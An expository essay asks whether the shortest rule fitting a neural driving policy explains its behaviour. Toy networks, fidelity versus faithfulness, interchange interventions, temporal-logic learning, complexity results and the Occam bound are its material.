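# Does the shortest rule that fits a neural policy explain why it acts?

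## What a short rule is supposed to explain

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action. In a self-driving car, the observation might be a camera image and the current speed, and the action might be a change in steering or braking. Engineers often use a neural network as the policy. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Training sets the weights. Even when a trained network drives well, nobody can tell from its weights what makes it brake.

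One response is rule extraction, which takes a trained network and derives from it a formula, a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a short program that people can read. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the work to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant derived if-then rules from a simple network so that an expert system built on it could explain its conclusions. Most of the early literature deals with classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. A policy that chooses among a few actions has the same form, with actions in place of categories, so the methods carry over. But a policy's actions affect which states come next, so if a rule replaces the network, a single error can steer the car into situations that the network would never have reached.

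Many rules usually fit the same network, and researchers tend to prefer the shortest. The shortest consistent rule is the smallest expression that agrees with the network on every sampled case, given a stated language and a stated measure of length. Some search algorithms find such rules exactly, and others approximately. One reason for the preference is that shorter rules are easier to read. Under the criteria in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), a rule set is more comprehensible when it has fewer rules and fewer conditions in each. The other reason is that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation is right. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) cites work by the philosopher Paul Thagard that lists simplicity, in the sense of few extra assumptions, among three marks of the best explanation.

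Preferring short rules for inference requires a view about what happens inside the network, while preferring them for readability does not, so the inference motive is the one that needs defending. Diederich doubts even the readability motive. He finds it "far from obvious" that a small rule set always explains best, since that depends on what the user wants to know.

### Agreement on the sampled states

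A toy example shows how much a short rule can leave open. Suppose a driving policy receives three yes-or-no signals: r for a red light, c for a stopped car ahead, and p for a pedestrian in the road. Three digits in that order describe a state, so 110 means a red light and a stopped car but no pedestrian. The policy either brakes or drives on. The record covers only two states, 000, where the car drove on, and 110, where it braked.

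Let the language contain the three signals and the words "and", "or" and "not", and let the length of a rule be the number of signals it contains. "Always brake" and "never brake" each fail on one of the two states, and "brake if and only if p" fails on 110. Two rules of length one fit both states, "brake if and only if r" and "brake if and only if c", and nothing in the data favors one over the other. An analyst who concludes that the policy brakes for red lights has chosen that rule by taste, or by the order in which a program happened to search.

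The observations fit many more rules than the two that tie for shortest. Three signals give eight states, so there are 2^8 = 256 ways to assign one of two actions to each state. Two observations fix the action in two of those states, which leaves 2^6 = 64 possible assignments. A preference for short rules narrows these to two, but both are wrong, because the network computes "c or p" and ignores the light.

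Yet each rule makes good on the weakest claim that anyone can attach to it, that it matches the network on the sampled states. The usual measure of this is fidelity, the share of cases in which rule and network give the same output. Zhou writes it as

fidelity = 1 − Prob[R(x) ≠ N(x)],

where R is the rule, N is the network and x ranges over a set of test cases. The choice of test cases does most of the work in this formula. On the two recorded states both rules score 100%. On all eight states, weighted equally, "brake if and only if r" scores 4 out of 8 and "brake if and only if c" scores 6 out of 8. Now take a log of 1,000 moments from ordinary traffic: 600 in state 000, 390 in state 110 and 10 in state 001, where a pedestrian steps out on a clear road. Both rules score 99%. The ten disagreements are the ten pedestrians.

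Diederich describes a similar real case. He and his colleagues trained a support vector machine, another kind of opaque classifier, to detect emotional tone in business news, then trained a decision tree to copy its classifications of 120 articles. The tree got 1.7% of those classifications wrong. Under cross-validation, which tests a tree on articles withheld from its training, the error rose to 13.3%, and the tree, which had eight positive cases to learn from, missed nearly all the positives.

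Fidelity is also different from accuracy, the share of cases in which the rule gives the *right* answer. If a good driver brakes for any of the three signals, the network makes one mistake, in state 100, where it runs a red light. The rule "r or c or p" is right in all eight states but matches the network in seven, while "c or p" matches the network in all eight but is right in seven. No rule can be perfect on both measures, a conflict that Zhou calls the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. He traces it to a confusion of two goals. Someone who wants a readable system that works should drop fidelity, and someone who wants to understand the network should drop accuracy, because a rule that corrects the network's errors hides how the network works. Only the second goal matters for explaining why a policy acts.

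### Agreement on every state

More observations help. The network drives on in state 100, which eliminates "brake if and only if r", and brakes in state 001, which eliminates "brake if and only if c". No rule of length one now fits all four observations, and the only rule of length two that does is "c or p".

That rule is correct in all eight states, but the four observations do not establish it, because sixteen assignments still fit them. Whether a single rule is shortest also depends on the language chosen for writing rules. If the language included the operator "exactly one of", counted as the same length as "or", then "exactly one of c and p" would tie with "c or p". The two rules disagree in state 011, where there is both a stopped car and a pedestrian, and "exactly one of c and p" would have the car drive on.

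With three signals, an analyst can verify the stronger claim, that the rule matches the network on all inputs, by trying all eight states. Nobody can try every input to a policy that takes camera images, so the claim needs a proof from the weights or it remains an extrapolation from samples.

Andrews and colleagues sorted extraction methods by how much of the network they use. Decompositional methods use the weights to derive a small rule for each unit, then combine these into rules for the whole network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its outputs and fit a readable model, called a surrogate, to the pairs so that it imitates the network. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) still use this division in *From MLPs to Logic*, where they classify their own method as pedagogical. They fit a decision tree to the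 outputs of a network that classifies breast tumours and turn the tree into 14 rules. They warn readers not to take the rules for an exact representation of the network.

A pedagogical method can in principle match the policy's output on every input, if there are few enough inputs. It can't go beyond that, because it uses only the policy's outputs.

### Agreement with the steps inside

The strongest claim is that the rule's intermediate steps match the network's. A rule can agree with a network on every input without this being true, as two small networks illustrate. Both compute "c or p", regardless of r.

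Network A has two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output. The first outputs c and the second outputs p. The output unit adds the two and brakes if the sum is at least 0.5. In network B, the first hidden unit also outputs c, but the second computes p − c and replaces any negative result with zero. It therefore equals 1 only when there is a pedestrian and no stopped car (p and not c). The output unit works the same way as in network A.

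| c | p | Hidden units in A | Sum in A | Hidden units in B | Sum in B | Action of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | drive on |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | brake |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | brake |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | brake |

We can tell these networks apart by changing their internal values, but not by querying their outputs. Suppose c = 1 and p = 1, and we force the first hidden unit to zero without changing the input, so that B's second unit still receives c directly. In network A, the sum falls from 2 to 1 and the car still brakes, while in network B it falls from 1 to 0 and the car drives on. The point applies well beyond toy networks, and there are proofs that a network's behaviour does not determine its mechanism, meaning the intermediate quantities it computes and the way they cause its output.

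Forcing a unit to zero shows that the unit matters, but it shows less about what the unit carries. To test that, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, record an internal activation, and substitute it for the corresponding activation in a run on a second input. One test of the hypothesis that the second hidden unit carries p is to record its value on c = 1, p = 1 and insert it into a run on c = 0, p = 1. There is a pedestrian in both runs, so if the hypothesis holds, the swap should change nothing. Network A keeps braking. In network B, the inserted value is 0, the sum drops to 0, and the car drives on, so the second unit in B carries something other than p.

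An analyst can test a whole rule in this way. The analyst treats "c or p" as a three-step program: fetch c, fetch p, brake if either is 1. The analyst then assigns the first two steps to the two hidden units, makes the same swap in the program and the network, and checks whether the outcomes agree. With two units, four inputs to run on and four to take values from, there are 32 possible swaps. The program predicts the outcomes of all 32 in network A and 28 in network B. A longer program, "c or (p and not c)", predicts all 32 in network B and 28 in network A.

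This is the difference between fidelity and faithfulness. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes the computation that produced the output, and not just the output. The rule "c or p" is the shortest rule for both networks and has perfect fidelity to both, but it is fully faithful to only one.

Reading the weights does not by itself solve this problem. Suppose a decompositional method examines network B and correctly reports its second unit as "p and not c". The combined rule, "c or (p and not c)", is logically equivalent to "c or p", so any procedure that looks for the shortest form will shorten it to "c or p" and discard the mechanism the method had found.

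The two cars always do the same thing on yes-or-no signals, but they can behave differently on other inputs. Suppose an engineer replaces the detectors with new ones that report confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and on a foggy evening both c and p come out at 0.4. Network A applies its threshold to the sum of the signals, which is 0.8, and brakes. Network B applies its threshold to the larger signal, which it computes as 0.4 from its first unit plus 0 from its second, and drives on. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a rule was fitted on and the inputs it is used on. "Matches on all inputs" was true only for a particular list of inputs, and the mechanism determines what happens on any others.

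Much of the literature has nevertheless treated matching outputs as evidence of matching reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed how researchers test explanations of language-processing networks and found three unstated assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without defending it, and networks A and B are a counterexample. They point out that, under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations of models that make the same decisions. An analyst who described A and B correctly would fail that test.

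The assumption is partly right. If a rule and a network give different outputs, the rule cannot be a complete account of the network's computation, so low fidelity counts against a rule. But high fidelity does not show that the rule describes that computation. Zhou advises those who want to understand a network's working mechanism to make their rules replicate its behaviour as closely as possible. This advice is sound for rejecting rules but too weak to confirm one.

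Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and they argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Explanations lose information by simplifying, so nearly all of them go wrong on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and regions of the input space. The toy case supports this view. The four failed swaps of "c or p" in network B all depend on the combination of a stopped car and a pedestrian. For roads without pedestrians, the short rule is a fully adequate account of B.

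An intervention gives evidence only about the system it is performed on. Alsowail and colleagues rebuilt their 14 tumour rules as a working model and then removed the rules one at a time. Removing one particular rule cut accuracy from 0.89 to 0.36, and they call that rule critical. This shows that the rebuilt model depends on the rule, but they never altered the original network, so it doesn't show whether anything inside the network corresponds to the rule. They also kept or dropped rules according to accuracy. By Zhou's argument, this suits the goal of a good, readable classifier but may make the rules match the network less closely.

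The same issue arises in real driving policies. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied networks that take in camera images and write out a chain of reasoning before they output a path for the car. They call the text mechanistically faithful if the network actually computes the action from it. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the text, the car's path must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original plan by another route. They call the text behaviourally faithful if scene, reasoning and action are consistent in recorded runs. Given a perfect judge of consistency, mechanistic faithfulness implies behavioural faithfulness, but the reverse does not hold, because a network can generate consistent text and still compute the action by a route that bypasses it.

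Foutter and colleagues also compared two versions of one driving model, before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), on 200 samples. The later version often predicted better paths even where an annotator judged its text no better than before, or worse. This is only suggestive, because the comparison involved no intervention, and they call the link between text and driving inconclusive. They consider interventions generally impractical as a training target, so they train against a learned judge of consistency instead, which does not rule out the bypass.

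### Fitting a rule and acting because of it

Philosophers met this problem in the study of grammar. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines Danish schoolboys who learn English from two different grammars. The grammars generate exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, but each *guides* the speech of only the half who learned it. For Quine, a grammar fits speech when it describes it truly, while guiding is "a matter of cause and effect".

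For Quine, a rule guides speakers only if they know it and can state it. A braking network cannot state rules, so by this standard no rule guides it. But Quine also discusses a middle position, which he attributes to the linguist Noam Chomsky, that native speakers follow one system of rules they cannot put into words. Quine questions what evidence could support this. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Speakers' agreement about which sentences are well formed cannot show that they tacitly use the first, since both grammars allow the same sentences. Quine therefore asks for some further disposition to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances. King's *Quine and Chomsky* reports a general consensus that Chomsky met this demand, but argues that he did not.

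Quine also rejects simplicity as a guide to the hidden rules speakers follow. If every rival system were hopelessly complicated, so that two speakers could be presumed to share the same rules, he argues that the grammarian could go on as before and pick the simplest system that yields the right sentences. The idea of a hidden *right* system has content only where several equivalent systems are comparably simple, and there simplicity cannot choose between them. The same argument, applied to actions instead of sentences, counts against inferring a policy's mechanism from its shortest rule.

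Unlike Quine's grammarian, a researcher studying a neural network can change one quantity inside it and run the same input again. Networks A and B differ in what the car does on c = 1, p = 1 when the first hidden unit is set to zero, and that behavior is a disposition in an observable circumstance. For networks, then, the middle position between fitting a rule and guidance by a stated rule can be tested.

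Donald Davidson drew a parallel distinction for human action in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". In a passage quoted in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks 2004), he observes that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not do it for that reason. To have acted for that reason, the person must have acted "because he had the reason". Davidson took this "because" to be causal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he argued that if it were not, nothing would account for the fact that people have many reasons for what they do but act on only one.

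Causation alone is not enough, as Davidson's counterexample shows. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. The cause has to work in the right way, and Speaks notes that it is hard to say what that way is. A milder version of this difficulty arises in studies of networks. Zeroing a unit may change the output simply because it disrupts the computation. An interchange intervention is a stricter test, because the output must change as it would if the unit carried what the explanation assigns to it.

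The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* reports Jonathan Dancy's view that people use a single notion of a reason to answer two questions, one about what counts in favour of an action and one about what motivated it. A pedestrian in the road counts in favour of braking whatever happens inside the network, so rule extraction bears on the second question. For people, Davidson answered that question with a pair of mental states: a favourable attitude towards some kind of action, and a belief that this action is of that kind. As *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* (2013) summarises the theory, the reason is a mental event or state that causes a movement of the body, so explanations by reasons are causal explanations. This sense of "reason" can be adapted to a network by keeping the cause and leaving out the mental state. Some philosophers reject the causal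 reading and identify the operative reason by the intention that accompanies the action, but that helps here only if one is prepared to credit the network with intentions.

In this reduced sense, a network's reason for an output is an intermediate quantity that carries specific information about the input and through which that information causes the output. The definition leaves open whether the network believes or wants anything. Under it, the two networks brake for different reasons when a stopped car and a pedestrian are both ahead. Network B brakes because of the car. The pedestrian adds nothing to its sum, although a pedestrian alone would have been enough to make it brake, so it is false that network B braked because of the pedestrian. In network A, both signals reach the output and either would have been enough, so "It braked because of the pedestrian" is true but incomplete.

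## How the shortest rule is computed

The rule "c or p" is easy to find by hand because three signals allow only a few short candidates. With twenty signals, the search needs an algorithm. Some algorithms return a rule and guarantee that no shorter one fits. Their other guarantees depend on the input, which may be a table of states, a set of recorded runs or the network itself.

### Shrinking a truth table

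*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets people ask a robot about its controller, such as when it takes a certain action. Hayes and Shah argue that even a co-worker who can read the control code may get little insight from it. Their system collects the states in which the robot takes the action, describes each state by yes-or-no facts, and shortens the description with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, named partly after the philosopher who rejected simplicity as a guide to speakers' hidden rules.

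For the driving network from the previous section, the algorithm starts with the list of states in which the car brakes: 001, 010, 011, 101, 110 and 111. The digits again stand for red light, stopped car and pedestrian. The algorithm merges any two entries that differ in a single digit and puts a dash where they differ. For example, 001 and 011 merge into 0-1, which means a pedestrian and no red light, with or without a stopped car. Seven pairs merge, giving 0-1, -01, 01-, -10, -11, 1-1 and 11-.

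The algorithm then repeats the step on the merged entries if their dashes are in the same place. 0-1 and 1-1 merge into --1, and 01- and 11- merge into -1-. The remaining pairs give the same two results. The entries that can't merge further are the prime implicants, conditions that guarantee the action but would not if any part were dropped. Here they are --1, which means "p", and -1-, which means "c". Finally, the algorithm picks the smallest set of prime implicants that covers every braking state. Only "p" covers 001 and only "c" covers 010, so the answer is "c or p".

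The algorithm's rule agrees with the table in every row, and no smaller rule of the same form does. The rule must be a list of "and" clauses joined by "or", so it can be longer than an equivalent rule in another form. For a network that computes "c and (r or p)", the algorithm returns "(c and r) or (c and p)", which mentions signals four times instead of three.

The table is rarely complete for a real robot. In the four observations from the previous section, the car drove on in 000 and 100 and braked in 001 and 110. If an engineer enters the two braking states and treats everything else as "does not brake", the two states can't be merged because they differ in all three digits. The resulting rule is "(r and c and not p) or (p and not r and not c)", which has six signals, counting repeats.

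The engineer can instead mark the four unvisited states as "don't care", so the algorithm can use them in a merge wherever that helps. Then 001 merges with 011, 101 and 111 into --1, while 110 merges with 010, 011 and 111 into -1-. The resulting rule, "c or p", uses two signals, and it is shorter only because the algorithm could use the four states in which nobody has observed the car.

The rule is provably the shortest of its form that fits the table. The proof extends to the network only if the table lists every state, which takes more than a million rows for twenty signals.

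### Rules about the order of events

Some behaviour depends on the order of events, which a table of single states cannot express. Linear temporal logic adds words for time to "and", "or" and "not". Its formulas describe traces, which are records of what was true at each successive moment.

In an example with a car waiting at a traffic light, g means "the light is green" and m means "the car is moving". "Eventually m" is true of a trace if the car moves at some moment, and "always (not m)" is true if it never does. "(not m) until g" is true if the light turns green at some moment and the car stands still at every moment before that.

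In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) gave an algorithm that finds the smallest formula that is true of every wanted trace and false of every unwanted one. They measure size by the number of distinct subformulas. For example, "(not m) until g" has size four because its subformulas are m, "not m", g and the whole formula.

The algorithm uses a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of constraints. For a given size n, the variables encode which symbol occupies each of the formula's n positions, how the positions connect, and whether each part of the formula is true at each moment of each trace. The constraints give the symbols their usual meaning and require the whole formula to be true at the start of every wanted trace and false at the start of every unwanted one. If the solver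 finds an assignment, the algorithm reads the formula from it. If no assignment exists, no formula of size n fits, and the algorithm tries n + 1. Because it starts at n = 1, the first formula it finds is as small as possible.

This sample has two wanted and two unwanted traces. Each cell lists what is true at that moment, and the last column repeats forever.

| Trace | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 onwards |
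|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted, early green | nothing | g | g, m | g, m |
| Wanted, late green | nothing | nothing | g | g, m |
| Unwanted, early start | nothing | m | g, m | g, m |
| Unwanted, late start | nothing | nothing | m | g, m |

A formula that separates the wanted traces from the unwanted ones must mention both the light and the car's movement, because the light behaves identically in "wanted, late green" and "unwanted, early start", and the car moves at the same moments in "wanted, early green" and "unwanted, late start". A formula of size three that mentions both signals can contain only one connective, and none of the available ones separates the traces. At size four, the solver finds "(not m) until g".

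The algorithm could equally have returned "always (if m then g)", which also has size four and fits the sample. That formula describes a car that moves only on green, whereas "(not m) until g" describes a car that waits for the first green light. If the car sets off when the light turns green and is still moving when it turns red, "(not m) until g" is true and "always (if m then g)" is false. The sample cannot show which formula describes the policy. Neider and Gavran acknowledge that several inequivalent minimal formulas may exist and express no preference among them. Their algorithm can produce further formulas on request, so it is worth asking for more than one.

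They also tried the method on a protocol that three computers use to elect a leader. In some runs, the computers committed to different leaders. Given 20 consistent and 20 inconsistent runs, the algorithm returned a formula meaning that computer 1 received no message from computer 2 before committing to a leader. This was exactly the difference between the two kinds of run, and it suggested a reason for the fault.

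A short rule is not inherently more likely to describe a cause than a symptom, so whether it explains a fault also depends on the vocabulary people choose. Neider and Gavran deliberately left out of the record which leader each computer had committed to. Had they included it, the algorithm could have returned the rule that computer 1 chose itself and computer 2 chose itself, which restates the fault.

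In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to policies trained with reinforcement learning. Their input is a set of Markov chains rather than a set of runs. Each chain is a complete model of how a policy behaves in an environment with some randomness. In one example, an agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office on a partly slippery floor without hitting a decoration. A possible formula is that with probability at least 0.9 the agent eventually has coffee and later reaches the office, and that with probability at least 0.9 it always avoids the decoration.

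The search again goes through formulas in order of size, up to a fixed limit. For each candidate, a model checker computes its probability over all possible runs of each chain, so a formula that passes is true of the modelled behaviour, not just of a recorded part of it. The formula describes what distinguishes good policies from bad ones, but not how any of them works inside.

### Facts that guarantee a decision

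All of these methods look for a rule that covers many situations. Another approach starts from a single decision and asks which facts about the situation were enough to fix it. A set of facts is a *sufficient reason* for an action if the network takes that action in every state where those facts hold, whatever else is true. In symbols, if z is the set of facts, π the policy and a the action, then

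for every state s: if z ⊆ s, then π(s) = a.

A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any one fact makes it insufficient. In state 111, all three signals are on, and the network that computes "c or p" has two minimal sufficient reasons for braking: "there is a stopped car" and "there is a pedestrian". "There is a red light" is not a sufficient reason.

A red light alone is not sufficient for the car to brake, because in state 100 the light is red, the road is clear and the car drives on. This one state refutes the claim even if it never occurred in traffic. Analyzing the network itself reveals the state, but checking only the log can miss it. In the log of 1,000 moments from the previous section, the light was red 390 times and the car braked every time, so a method based only on the log would accept the red light as sufficient.

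To search for such counterexamples, the analyst translates the network's weights and units into constraints, then adds the constraints that the chosen facts hold and that the network takes a different action. The facts are sufficient if a solver proves that no state meets all the constraints, and insufficient if it finds such a state.

Finding a minimal reason then takes one pass. The algorithm starts with the complete state, which is trivially sufficient, and deletes each fact in turn, restoring it if the remaining facts are not sufficient. The result is minimal, but it may not be the *smallest* sufficient reason. Suppose a network brakes for a pedestrian, or for a red light together with a stopped car, and all three are present. If the algorithm deletes the pedestrian first, it ends with the red light and the stopped car, but if it deletes the red light first, it ends with the pedestrian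 alone. To be sure of finding the smallest reason, an algorithm must in effect rule out every smaller set of facts, and the number of such sets grows exponentially.

*Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) extends the method from single decisions to sequences. In its running example, Yvette must pay a road toll with cash or a pass and has neither. Under her policy, she goes to a cash machine, where she withdraws cash if it is sunny and buys a pass online if it is not.

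The weather does not affect Yvette's first action, so it does not appear in a minimal reason for driving to the cash machine. It does appear in the reason for the whole sequence, because her second action would be different in the rain. A user who sees "it is sunny" in an explanation of how to pay a toll learns that the policy depends on the weather, which is odd. If Yvette held both cash and a pass, either one would be a valid reason for driving straight to the toll gate.

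Selvey and colleagues prove that a sequence of actions can be explained by checking each step separately. This avoids putting a copy of the network into the constraints for every step, which soon makes the problem too large to solve. The algorithm starts with the chosen facts, updates them using the known effects of each action, and tests at each step whether the facts that remain guarantee the next action. For n steps and m facts, this takes at most about n × m tests. The proof assumes that the analyst has an exact model of what each action does and that an action's effects don't depend on circumstances.

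The algorithm was tested on networks trained for four standard planning problems. In one of these, a robot carries balls between two rooms, and most explanations used a quarter of the input facts. The algorithm called the solver 16 times with one ball and 1,442 times with fourteen. The version with repeated copies of the network was 5 to 10 times slower across the benchmarks and failed on the ball problem with more than four balls.

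Selvey and colleagues kept these networks small with a form of training that removes most of the connections, because ordinary networks of the same type were too large for the solver. Their sliding puzzles had a two-by-two grid. The proofs hold only up to the solver's numerical precision, and the researchers discarded ten problems in which the solver's solutions violated the constraints too badly.

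A sufficient reason is a stronger result than agreement on samples, since it holds for every state that shares the facts in the reason. But although the solver computes it from the weights, it depends only on which action the network takes in each state, so networks A and B from the previous section have the same sufficient reasons. When a stopped car and a pedestrian are both ahead, "there is a pedestrian" is a minimal sufficient reason for both networks to brake, even though the pedestrian is not why network B brakes.

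### Why tools return a short rule

Finding the shortest rule exactly takes a lot of computation, and for temporal formulas there is good reason to think it always will. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, studied formulas built from "next", "eventually", "always", "and" and "or". They prove that finding the smallest formula is NP-complete for 19 of the 32 possible selections from these five operators, including the full set. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

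One proof by Mascle and colleagues uses the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. Given several committees, the problem is to find the smallest group of people that includes at least one member of each. The proof turns each committee into a wanted trace that lists its members one after another, with blanks for everyone else, and adds one unwanted trace of only blanks. The formula "eventually (Ann or Bob)" separates the wanted traces from the unwanted one exactly when every committee includes Ann or Bob. Mascle and colleagues show that if the smallest such group has k people, it gives a formula of size 2k, and no smaller formula separates the traces. A program that always found the smallest formula quickly would therefore also solve the hitting set problem quickly.

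Trying every formula works only for very small sizes. By one count, an alphabet of three letters gives at most 32^k formulas of size up to k. This bound is about a million for k = 4 and about a trillion for k = 8. For some sets of operators, even finding a fitting formula within a certain factor of the smallest size is NP-hard.

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, add "until" and trace the difficulty to operators that join two parts, such as "and" or "until". The problem is NP-complete when a formula may contain any number of these operators, but easy for linear temporal logic if the analyst fixes a limit on them in advance. The result is then only the shortest formula within that limit, if one exists.

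Checking a given rule is also hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) considers rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero as in network B, deciding whether such a rule holds for all inputs is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample proves a rule false, although finding one may take a very long time. There is in general no known short proof that a rule is true.

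In the argument, Wurm builds a network from a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The network outputs 1 if the input satisfies every clause, and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "the output is always below 1" is therefore true exactly when no input satisfies every clause. Deciding whether this is so is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

One can also ask whether any network could obey a whole set of rules together, and whether those rules fix the output for every input. Wurm shows that both questions are co-NP-hard for rules built from simple ranges of values. He also proves that no finite set of the if-then rules he considers can determine a ReLU network's numerical output everywhere, unless that output is constant. Inside some region where all the rules are satisfied, one can always change the function slightly without breaking any of them. A finite set can still fix which *action*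 the network chooses, because many different numerical outputs lead to the same action.

These are worst-case results, and particular problems can be much easier. Neider and Gavran's exact algorithm solved many of their 192 artificial samples but often ran out of time when the traces totalled more than about 2,000 moments. Their faster version finds minimal formulas for small subsets of the traces and combines them in a decision tree. With the best settings, it never timed out. Its formulas still fit every trace, and about 70% were as small as the exact algorithm's. On average, the formulas were 1.41 times larger, and a few were four times larger.

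Other tools don't guarantee the shortest rule. *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (Walke, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) trains a network whose units imitate temporal operators, rounds its activations to 0 or 1, and reads a formula from the result. The raw formulas had an average size of 3,278,367. Espresso, which simplifies truth tables by heuristic search, reduced the average to 650, and a program that rewrites temporal formulas by fixed rules reduced it to 17.

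A formula of size 17 is readable, which is enough for many purposes. But there may be a shorter equivalent formula that neither program found, just as deleting in a different order may lead to a smaller sufficient reason. Someone who infers a network's mechanism from its simplest description is therefore starting from a description that has not been shown to be the simplest.

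## What mathematics guarantees about short rules

There are few short rules, and a rule that often disagrees with a network has many chances to fail over thousands of observations. A short rule that fits them all is therefore unlikely to do so by luck. This is the best argument for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The exact form of this argument is called the Occam bound.

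### How many observations a short rule needs

Suppose an analyst fixes a list of candidate rules, H, before looking at any data. She then samples m states independently from some distribution, such as ordinary traffic, and records what the network does in each. Call a rule bad if it disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of that distribution. A bad rule matches the network on one sampled state with probability less than 1 − ε, so it matches on all m states with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the list has |H| rules, the chance that even one bad rule fits every sample is less than |H| × e^(−εm). That chance is at most δ if

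m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many samples, the analyst can have confidence 1 − δ that every rule on the list that fits every sample has an error rate of at most ε.

If each rule is 20 bits long, there are at most 2^20 rules, about a million. For an error rate of 1% (ε = 0.01) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln |H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so 1,686 samples are enough. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rules, but 3,073 samples are enough, about 69 more for each extra bit.

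A refinement gives shorter rules a better guarantee from the same data. The analyst uses a code in which no rule's code word is the beginning of another's, and gives each rule of L bits a share δ/2^L of the permitted chance of failure. The shares add up to at most δ. With confidence 1 − δ, every rule that fits then has an error rate of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,686 samples, the bound on the error rate is 1% for a 20-bit rule and about 0.4% for a 5-bit rule. A rule that only lists the recorded action for each sampled state needs about 1,686 bits, so its bound is about 69%. That bound is useless when there are two actions, because a coin toss is wrong only half the time.

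In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer and colleagues showed that any fast method for finding a nearly minimal rule that fits the observations is also a fast learning algorithm, meaning that its rules probably have a low error rate. Because the rule need only be nearly minimal, the result can apply to tools that return a short rule without proving it the shortest. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. If a class of rules stays the same when one adds lists of exceptions to its members, then anything learnable in this sense is learnable by finding compact rules that fit. The size of their rules depended on δ, and Keinath-Esmail removed that dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023).

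The guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples, and even there it allows some errors. A rule with a 1% error rate could be wrong about every pedestrian in the traffic log described earlier. Requiring agreement on every state makes the bound useless. With 20 yes-or-no signals and all 2^20 states equally likely, a rule that is wrong in a single state has an error rate of about one in a million. Ruling out all such rules takes about 17.7 million random samples, while the complete table has only about one million rows.

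The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy for a policy. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces 1,686 frames in under a minute, but they all show much the same stretch of road.

The derivation uses the length of a rule only to count rules. A list of a million very long formulas, fixed in advance, would have the same guarantee as the list of all 20-bit formulas. So the bound supports choosing from a small list, and shortness matters because it is a convenient way to keep the list small. The derivation also uses only the network's outputs, so "c or p" has the same guarantee for both braking networks, A and B.

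### Why a simple function is not yet a mechanism

The Occam bound does not explain why any short rule should fit a neural network. Part of the reason may be that networks are biased towards simple functions before training begins. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, and in 2025 Mingard and colleagues called this bias an inbuilt Occam's razor.

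A single unit with two signals, x and y, shows how such a tendency can arise. Each of its two weights can be −1, 0 or 1, and its bias, a fixed number added to the weighted sum, can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, which gives 36 settings. The unit outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Twelve settings compute "always 0" and twelve compute "always 1". The other twelve each compute a different function, such as "x", "x and y" or "x or not y". No setting computes "exactly one of x and y" or its opposite. A random setting therefore gives a constant two times in three, compared with one time in eight for a random choice among the sixteen possible functions.

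The strength of the tendency depends on the available settings. If the bias can only be −0.5 or 0.5, constants make up less than half of the settings (8 of 18).

If this bias toward simple functions persists through training, it supports inferring that a short rule that matches the policy on sampled inputs also matches it on all inputs. Among the functions that fit the observations, the simple ones would be more probable from the start, so an analyst who extrapolates with a short rule would be right more often than one who picks any rule that fits. How much more often is an empirical question that depends on the network, the training and the measure of simplicity.

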